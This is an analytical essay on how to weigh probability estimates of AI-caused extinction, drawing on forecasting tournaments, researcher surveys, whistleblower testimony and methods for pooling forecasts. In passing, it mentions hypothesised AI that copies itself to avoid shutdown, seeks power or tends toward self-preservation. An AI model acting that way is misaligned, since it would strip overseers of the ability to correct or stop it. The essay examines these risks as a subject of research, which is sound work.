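The Brier and log scores differ most on unlikely events. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 1.96 and 2.00, but their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who called the event impossible gets a Brier score of 2 and can recover on later questions, but no later forecast can offset a log score of minus infinity. Karger and colleagues therefore prefer the log score for questions about extinction. Some scholars would also penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates, because missing a real threat is worse than raising a false alarm. Karger and colleagues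 reject this because forecasts that lean towards caution would damage the field's credibility. They would rather have forecasters report what they believe and let policymakers allow for the stakes afterwards.

### Records on rare events

Superforecasters, who are selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, earned their records mostly on questions that resolve within a couple of years, such as what would happen to Spanish bond yields during the Greek debt crisis. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that such a record is evidence about extinction. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe them. That is partly because most people give an alien landing such a low prior that hardly anyone's word could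 overcome it, but also because a record is evidence only about questions similar to the ones that produced it. Narayanan and Kapoor think no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI.

They also argue that you can't tell from a forecaster's record whether they habitually overstate tiny risks. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G each predict a set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. F is therefore the better forecaster, and they ask how many forecasts each must make before F has a 95% chance of outscoring G.

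G is wrong on only one event in a hundred. On those events F's average advantage is around 0.01 under the log rule and 0.0001 under the Brier rule, so over all events it is about 0.0001 and 0.000001. The score on a single event varies by chance far more than this, with a variance of about 0.1. The random variation in an average of N scores shrinks only with the square root of N, so making it much smaller than F's advantage takes on the order of 10⁸ forecasts under the log rule and 10¹² under the Brier rule. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could ever detect a systematic overestimate of tail risks.

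That conclusion depends heavily on the set-up. F and G predict different events, so one of them may get easier events. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on the 99% of events where they agree, and most of the luck would cancel out. F would then need only about 100,000 questions under either rule.

Most of those questions are still a waste of time, because they have true probabilities above 1%. Suppose an organiser picks only questions on which the true probability is below 1%, again spread evenly. F's average advantage on each is then 0.0025 under the log rule, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. F has a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which takes

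(1.645 × 0.05 ÷ 0.0025)² ≈ 1,080 questions

If the true probabilities are far below 1%, a few hundred forecasts are enough to test whether someone says "1%" too readily. If each of 300 unrelated events has a 1% chance of happening, about three should happen. The chance that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so if none does, the forecaster's probabilities were probably too high.

A tournament could therefore expose a forecaster who never goes below 1%, but it would take a lot of work. A participant in a 2022 tournament recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast, and at that pace a thousand forecasts would take 1,500 hours. The method soon becomes impractical for smaller probabilities. By the same reasoning, testing someone who says "one in a million" would take about three million questions. The events that an organiser could find in such numbers would be things like coups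 and air crashes, which have long historical records. A forecaster could do well on all of them by looking up frequencies and still have no idea how to judge the risk from AI.

Underestimates of rare events are much easier to catch, because a single event that someone had called nearly impossible ruins their log score. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the high end of their range, though they note that, strictly, the best report is the mean. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% does best by reporting about 5%. The scoring rule hasn't distorted this estimate, even though it is 500 times the lower figure, because 5% is also what that person should consider a fair price for a bet on the event.

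### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament is the most thorough attempt so far to have people with forecasting records and people with specialist knowledge estimate the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran it from June to October. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI and the rest studied biological, nuclear, climate or general long-run risks. Many of the experts came from effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. About 42% of them had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

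Participants had 59 questions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams, which debated again before everyone submitted revised individual forecasts. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for written rationales that helped others predict well.

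A catastrophe, in the tournament's terms, kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction means a population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, in an overview written with the institute, gives these medians for AI:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
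| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their median for 2030 is 200 times as high. Even so, both groups thought the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks should go toward reducing AI risk.

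Disagreement within each group was much larger than the difference between the medians. The middle half of the AI experts' answers on extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48, so which AI expert a reader listens to matters more than whether he listens to AI experts or superforecasters. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more. The highest superforecaster's probability was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, and some superforecasters answered exactly zero. The AI experts' answers for 2100 were somewhat closer together, mostly between one in a thousand and near certainty, but their answers for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude.

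The disagreement about 2030 is less serious than it looks. Two people who say "one in a million" and "one in a billion" agree that extinction by 2030 isn't going to happen, and few people have practice telling such numbers apart. A survey of the public that accompanied the tournament shows how unstable estimates of small probabilities can be. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5% when respondents were asked for a percentage, and 1 in 30 million when they were asked for odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events.

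A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* asked whether the AI experts' 3% might come from the same effect. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller for experts and superforecasters than for the public, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. This is plausible, but the effect on the public was a factor of more than a million, and even a small fraction of that could account for the difference between 3% and 0.38%.

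The institute also found that people who gave high probabilities of catastrophe from AI tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. They may have noticed something that makes the century dangerous in general, such as weak international cooperation. Or they may be more inclined than others to expect disaster, in which case part of their p(doom) has little to do with AI.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check

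A tournament can't wait until 2100 to award prizes, and it could never award one for a correct forecast of extinction. For questions that resolve after 2030, the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts. In the basic version, an organiser splits good forecasters at random into two teams, and each team tries to predict the other's median. If you expect the other team to study the question carefully and report its best guess, your best prediction of its answer is your own best guess at the truth. The other team has the same incentive, and both teams learn their scores within days.

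Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring or to an ordinary scoring rule. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. So people trying to predict each other's forecasts can get close to the truth, at least where the available evidence points to it.

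The method's inventors acknowledge that both teams can score well without guessing carefully and honestly. The teams could agree on a number in advance, or both settle on an obvious one without doing any work. Random assignment and separate teams make this harder. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the method works only if effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which they doubt for AI extinction. They add that the 2022 medians are now public, so people in any later tournament could score well by guessing close to them.

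In the tournament, participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower probabilities of extinction. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts. If reciprocal scores indicate accuracy about the distant future, a reader should lean towards these lower figures. But one of these groups had only 16 people and the other only 5. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting superforecasters. They are a fairly small social group, and many of them have discussed forecasts with each other for years.

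A more basic problem is that participants who agree with the majority can predict its answers more easily than those who have to imagine how people who disagree with them think. Most participants gave low probabilities, so we should expect good reciprocal scores to go with low estimates even if the majority is wrong.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Few participants changed their forecasts much, even after months of discussion and with money offered for persuading others. Aumann's theorem rules out this kind of disagreement among people who share a prior and trust each other's reasoning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants were partly looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future because they ran little risk of an embarrassing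 correction. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

The overestimates suggest that the worried participants hadn't fully understood the other side, but the pattern of short-run and long-run forecasts is weaker evidence. Someone who had weighed the evidence perfectly and concluded that AI will become dangerous in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

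Participants have offered more mundane explanations for the failure to agree. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 questions each, which left little time for the main disagreements about AI. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and many superforecasters he met suspected that recent progress was hype. Others recalled anonymous teams of about a dozen people, hasty notes and waits of a week or more for a reply. One commenter cites dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If those figures are right, the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject. These accounts make the failure to agree less surprising, and they make it seem less likely that the final medians resulted from a real exchange of evidence.

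The tournament led the blogger Scott Alexander to lower his probability of extinction by AI from 33% to 20–25%. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he decided that neither bad incentives nor foolish participants could explain the low numbers, though he felt that the participants' arguments were poor. His odds fell from about 0.5 to between 0.25 and 0.33, so he treated the considered opinion of 169 people as evidence with a likelihood ratio of one half to two thirds, about as strong as a single suggestive experiment might be.

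He had reason to be cautious. The tournament ended before ChatGPT was released, and the estimate for an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, then rose from 6% to 15% within a year. But when the institute went back to some of the participants in May 2023, most kept their earlier estimates.

### Putting sceptics and worriers together

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single topic. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the results of this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two of them experts. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, all experts, through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. It chose the two groups because they disagreed,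 so their forecasts aren't representative of experts or forecasters in general.

Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the two groups' median odds fell from about 330 to about 210. Many participants said that the arguments in the project weren't what had changed their forecasts.

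Each side could summarise the other's case well, which suggests that they had not misunderstood each other. They also largely agreed about whether powerful AI is coming. The institute asked about AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

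The participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics wanted real demonstrations, so such a finding would worry them. The concerned group would be reassured if there were no such finding, because AI would have progressed for years without becoming dangerous in this way. But the institute expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by only about 1.2 points. It points out that people would already disagree less if a single question could settle much of the disagreement.

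Otherwise, the two sides tended to want different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were about whether alignment research would succeed, while the sceptics' best questions were about lethal new technologies and AI systems that try to gain power in harmful ways. A result that moved one side might therefore not move the other. Economic growth and progress in most AI abilities, which people often bring up in these debates, were poor cruxes for both sides.

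The groups were much closer on the distant future. The institute asked how likely AI is to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The median sceptic said 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping events around 2045, whereas the sceptics' median date was 2450. Much of the gap between 0.12% and 20% therefore comes from disagreement about when things might go wrong and how badly. Someone who hears only "0.12%" would think the sceptic is far less worried about AI than she is, even though many sceptics called their own numbers worryingly high.

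This disagreement reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to less intelligent ones, as the arrival of humans was to large mammals on most continents. They were also more willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted as a guide to the future.

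Readers of the summary disagreed about how to interpret this last difference. One pointed out that if the concerned participants trust such arguments only on AI, and not on other subjects, they may be making an exception for an idea they like. Another thought that anyone who predicts a break with history, as these participants do, has to argue from theory because the historical evidence points the other way. The first reader agreed but said this doesn't make the arguments any more reliable. If a long argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, that is a reason to doubt it.

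That reply has some force, but it assumes that good forecasters are also good at judging long arguments, which their records don't test. People can do well on most short-range questions by starting from past frequencies and adjusting a little. Someone who forecasts this way would nearly always be right to distrust theory, but might also distrust it in the rare case where it is sound. The institute says it would like to study how trust in theoretical arguments relates to forecasting accuracy.

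### How the early questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved (many of the 59 topics had several parts). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probabilities that they assigned to what actually happened on three tests of language models, and on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time it did, in July 2025:

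| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so that result should multiply by 3.7 a reader's odds that the experts are the better judges of AI progress. The four results together would multiply those odds by about 65 if they were independent. But language models improved faster than people expected, and that one surprise largely explains all four results, so the right figure is probably much closer to 3.7 than to 65.

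On other subjects the experts had no such advantage. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, superforecasters predicted a 2024 price of $4.50 per kilogram and experts predicted $3.50, but the price was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. In each case the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

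Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than simple rules predicting that nothing would change or that current trends would continue, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust. It found no significant correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their probability of any long-run disaster, so these records can't currently help anyone choose between 0.38% and 3%. With only 38 questions and participants of similar skill, the institute could easily have missed a modest correlation.

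### What a surprise about capabilities implies

People sometimes treat the surprises about AI progress as a refutation of low estimates of catastrophe. To see how far this is right, it helps to split the estimate into two factors:

P(AI catastrophe by 2100) ≈ P(powerful AI in time) × P(catastrophe by 2100, given powerful AI)

Faster progress raises the first factor, but the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration had already put it at 90%. Raising it to 100% without changing the second factor would increase the product only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

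In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour (or to transform the world as deeply). Among the superforecasters who replied, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Even on that assumption, the superforecasters' median was half the experts' original 2%.

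The second factor may change as well. Some sceptics had counted on governments and researchers having time to prepare for powerful AI, and they will have less time if it arrives decades earlier than those sceptics expected. A sceptic who was wrong about how fast AI would improve may also understand poorly how it works, which should lower a reader's trust in the rest of her estimate. Neither consideration determines how far the number should rise. Faster progress can even support the sceptics, if systems become very capable without showing the dangerous behaviour that the concerned group predicted.

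Many more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would count heavily against the superforecasters as judges of AI progress. It would be much weaker evidence about their 1% estimate of the chance of extinction if such AI exists, because no question resolved so far has tested that judgment.

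## How much many estimates add to one

Forecasting records can't yet show whose probability of AI catastrophe to trust, so a reader may go by how many people share a view. At the end of 2024, about half of the 1,489 AI researchers who answered a survey question on the subject gave 10% or more. Their answers together may count for little more than one if they could all be wrong for the same reason. Otherwise, hundreds of researchers seem less likely to be mistaken than one.

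### Errors that people share

Suppose ten people read the temperature from the same garden thermometer. Each misreads it slightly, and averaging their readings cancels most of these mistakes. But if the thermometer runs two degrees warm, the average will be about two degrees too high, no matter how many people read it.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), the decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler calculated how much such shared errors matter. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity. Their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance

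σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

If the errors were independent, m people would produce an average with variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent people who would do as well as the n correlated ones:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

When r is 0.8, ten estimates are worth 10 ÷ 8.2, or about 1.2, independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1 ÷ r, so no number of such estimates is worth more than 1.25 independent ones.

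| Correlation of errors (r) | Worth of 10 estimates | Worth of 1,489 estimates | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,489 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The same number m determines how far a group of researchers should move the reader who started at 0.1%. A researcher whose evidence had raised her probability from 1% to 20% gave him a likelihood ratio of 24.75, which raised his to 2.4%. Suppose several such researchers all report 20%, and treat each one's evidence as an equally reliable measurement with bell-shaped errors. The combined likelihood ratio is then 24.75 to the power m. If their errors are independent, three researchers raise his probability to 94%. If r is 0.8, ten researchers raise it to 4.8%, and no number of them can raise it above about 5.2%.

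A survey can't measure r. The answers show how far people differ from each other, but they don't reveal a mistake that everyone makes. The margin of error that pollsters report doesn't help, because it covers only chance variation in who answered. A reader has to guess r from how people formed their views.

The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the highest answers, 60 to 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University. As colleagues, they have probably discussed the subject, and if their estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the three would count as 1.15 independent estimates. Others called the risk low. Some said that nobody knows enough to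 give an estimate, and an average would leave them out.

### What surveys of AI researchers found

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has four times surveyed researchers who published at leading AI venues. It published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Survey taken | Respondents | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
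| 2016 | 352 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | "Extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the question behind the last two rows. The question asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without specifying a time period. In 2023, 1,321 of the respondents answered this version, and their mean estimate was 16.2%.

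For the newest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 replied, about 10%, and that 1,580 remained after the organisers removed those invited by mistake. The mean answer was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

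The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, and 51% of them gave 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%. If a few people in every hundred had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would probably not have changed between the two years.

The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. In that survey, 34% wanted AI to develop more slowly over the next five years and 34% wanted it to develop faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted, though the two surveys asked different questions.

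Nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 didn't reply, and those who fear AI may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses this worry for the 2023 round, when 15% replied. The organisers paid respondents and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. The best evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part in order to spread alarm.

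This makes it hard to blame the 5% on activists. It also suggests that the figure may have little to do with evidence about AI. If people who have barely considered the subject give the same median as everyone else, 5% may be what people say when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". If so, their answers share an error that a larger sample wouldn't remove.

AI Impacts makes the more modest claim that the surveys refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. That seems right, and it assumes only that the answers were sincere. The surveys don't show that extinction is researchers' biggest worry. When another survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk as the main one, according to Portfolio. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, which seems to describe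 the same survey, reports that most of their worries were more immediate and social. A researcher can consistently give extinction a 5% chance and spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation could be automated. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. In the newest survey, respondents put a 50% chance on the first by 2042 and on the second by 2098. Researchers evidently don't have settled opinions on such questions, since their answers depend so much on the wording.

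The answers about extinction vary less with the wording, but they are also inconsistent. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the main question. The median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for the version about extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control can't be more probable than extinction by AI in general. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

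Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that framing questions in terms of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human survival. This can't explain why researchers give 5% rather than 0.01%, unless merely reading the question makes people much more worried. But AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* cites a survey by Zhang and colleagues in which the median answer to a similar question was lower, at 2%.

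The public's median in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey changed by a factor of more than a million when the institute asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. The next survey of researchers could easily include the same examples for half of the respondents. We would learn more from that about what researchers mean by 5% than from another thousand answers to the old question.

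At a public event at Harvard, the audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, partly to the ranges, and partly to an added remark about AI development continuing "unimpeded", but nobody can tell after the fact how much each contributed.

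Readers can also misreport the answer to a clear question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts what share of panelists would say in 2030 that events had most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. According to a commenter under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected it after a critic objected. The two can differ widely, because someone who is certain that progress will be slow may still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid.

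### Who ends up answering

People choose their work partly based on what they believe about AI. Someone who expects a catastrophe has a reason to go into safety research, and someone who thinks building powerful AI is reckless has a reason not to build it. Safety researchers would therefore be more worried than developers even if neither group had learned anything from its work.

The direction of the bias in a survey of AI researchers is harder to guess. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. But people who expect AI to become powerful often fear it too, because only a powerful technology could take over the world. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025, in which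 academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. Those companies publish less than they used to, so AI Impacts probably reaches too few of their staff, which may make its median too low.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether sceptics know the arguments they reject. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Of these, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. He asked how much they agreed with various statements but did not ask for probabilities.

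Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Some 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal will tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

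Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But his correlation of −0.23 is weak and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. It could also arise because people who find the worry silly don't read about it. Most of the safety researchers he surveyed came from a safety fellowship, and even ten people who know all the terms and are very worried could produce much of the correlation.

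He also had each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology and one was an ordinary news article. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. This counts somewhat against the idea that sceptics simply haven't heard the arguments, though only 87 people continued past the reading, so he could have missed a modest effect. The safety researchers, for their part, knew less than the others about the more difficult concepts in machine learning.

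People who join a group also have reasons to express its views. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a survey of 44 people, had correctly predicted that staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would give much higher probabilities than everyone else. The institute may have hired people who already agreed with it, its staff may have persuaded each other, or they may share good evidence. In all three cases, a reader who has heard one staff member's estimate learns much less from the next.

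### Interested testimony and costly testimony

Many people who speak about AI risk gain something from what they say. An AI company may attract investors if its products seem powerful enough to be dangerous, but it may also attract regulation. Safety organisations raise money from people who are afraid of AI. Huang, who dismissed Hinton's 10 to 20%, sells the chips that AI companies need. Their statements are weaker evidence as a result, even if they are sincere, because they had a reason to make them whether or not they were true.

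In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at two of these companies, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. When the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are overrepresented.

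Testimony is harder to explain by self-interest when the speaker gives something up for it. Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain* quotes his accusation that both companies are "gambling with our lives" and his denial that the talk of extinction is a marketing stunt. An employee who only wanted to advertise the product wouldn't have needed to leave. But his resignation is weaker evidence if he had a good offer elsewhere, because he would have given up less.

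What Coxon gave up is evidence that he believes what he says, which is different from evidence that it's true. Suppose one employee in a thousand would be worried enough to resign publicly even if AI were safe. At a company with 3,000 employees, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If AI is dangerous, that chance can't be higher than 100%, so the likelihood ratio of hearing about one resignation is at most about 1.05. Thirty resignations would be much stronger evidence, unless the thirty people had persuaded each other.

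Coxon is a better witness to what his colleagues think. He wrote that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private, which he was in a position to observe. The Los Angeles Times reports that Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, supported him by writing that "we really do earnestly believe" in the danger. Their agreement makes it more likely that people inside the companies are sincerely worried.

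People who stay at AI companies are not necessarily less worried than those who leave. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and says he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. Whether someone resigns therefore depends on both their p(doom) and what they think they can achieve inside the company.

### Counting one estimate several times

Other well-known researchers spoke up within days of the resignation. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Hinton had also accepted Hubinger's 10% as reasonable. A reader following the news might count four independent warnings in a week.

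Some of these estimates repeat others. Hinton didn't arrive at the 10% himself, so counting it for both him and Hubinger counts much of it twice. Hinton's own estimates do add something. Christiano had published high probabilities three years earlier, so a reader who already knew them should count only the change in how soon he expected the danger. News reports also repeat estimates. Nanda's 10% is one man's opinion, even though it appears in both SMARTmania and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

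Deference causes a similar problem that is harder to see. Suppose Maria has studied AI risk closely and says 20%. Each of her four colleagues would say 2% on their own, but they respect her judgment and move halfway towards it, to 11%. The average of the five published numbers is 12.8%. If nobody had deferred, it would have been 5.6%. Maria's estimate gets 60% of the weight in the first average, although she is only one of five people. If the colleagues then take their agreement on 11% as confirmation, they may move even further, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

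Each colleague may have behaved sensibly, since it is often right to defer to someone who knows more. But a reader would be wrong to treat their numbers as five separate findings. To prevent this mistake, some writers publish an "independent impression", the probability they would hold if they gave no weight to other people's conclusions. They distinguish it from their "all-things-considered belief", which takes those conclusions into account and is what they would use to make decisions.

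An independent impression is more useful than an overall belief to someone combining many opinions, but less useful to someone who will hear only one. A journalist may also report it as what the writer really believes. Publishing both numbers would solve this, but hardly anyone asked for a p(doom) on television gives two. Even an honest independent impression isn't fully independent, because a person can set aside a colleague's conclusion but not the influence of the books and arguments that the colleague recommended years ago.

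### Combining 0.1% and 25%

Even a reader who knows where every estimate came from has to choose a formula for combining them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic began at 0.1% and the median concerned participant at 25%. The ordinary average, or linear pool, is about 12.6%. The geometric mean of the odds is

√(0.001001 × 0.3333) ≈ 0.0183

which is a probability of 1.8%. The first answer is seven times the second, and both come from the same two numbers.

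The linear pool suits a reader who thinks that one of the two groups has the right probability and that each is equally likely to be right. A 50% chance of a 25% risk is already a 12.5% risk, so the sceptics' number hardly changes the result, which would still be 12.5% if they had said one in a billion.

Using the geometric mean assumes that the two numbers measure the same thing, with errors that are equally likely to multiply or divide the odds by a given factor. This is close to Clemen and Winkler's comparison to people reading a thermometer. The geometric mean is hard to trust here because it gives the most influence to very low probabilities, which people are worst at telling apart. If the sceptics had said one in a billion, the result would be 0.002%, and if one person had said exactly zero, as some superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament, it would be zero whatever everyone else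 thought.

The geometric mean has the advantage of giving the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after averaging. Suppose both groups accept a finding that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The sceptics move to 1% and the concerned group to 77%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 15%. Applying the finding directly to the earlier 1.8% also gives 15%. With the linear pool, averaging the groups' new estimates gives 39%, but updating the earlier 12.6% gives 59%. On the linear pool's own assumption, 59% is correct, because the finding is also evidence about which group was right. The concerned group had thought such a finding more likely, so it should now have more than half of the weight.

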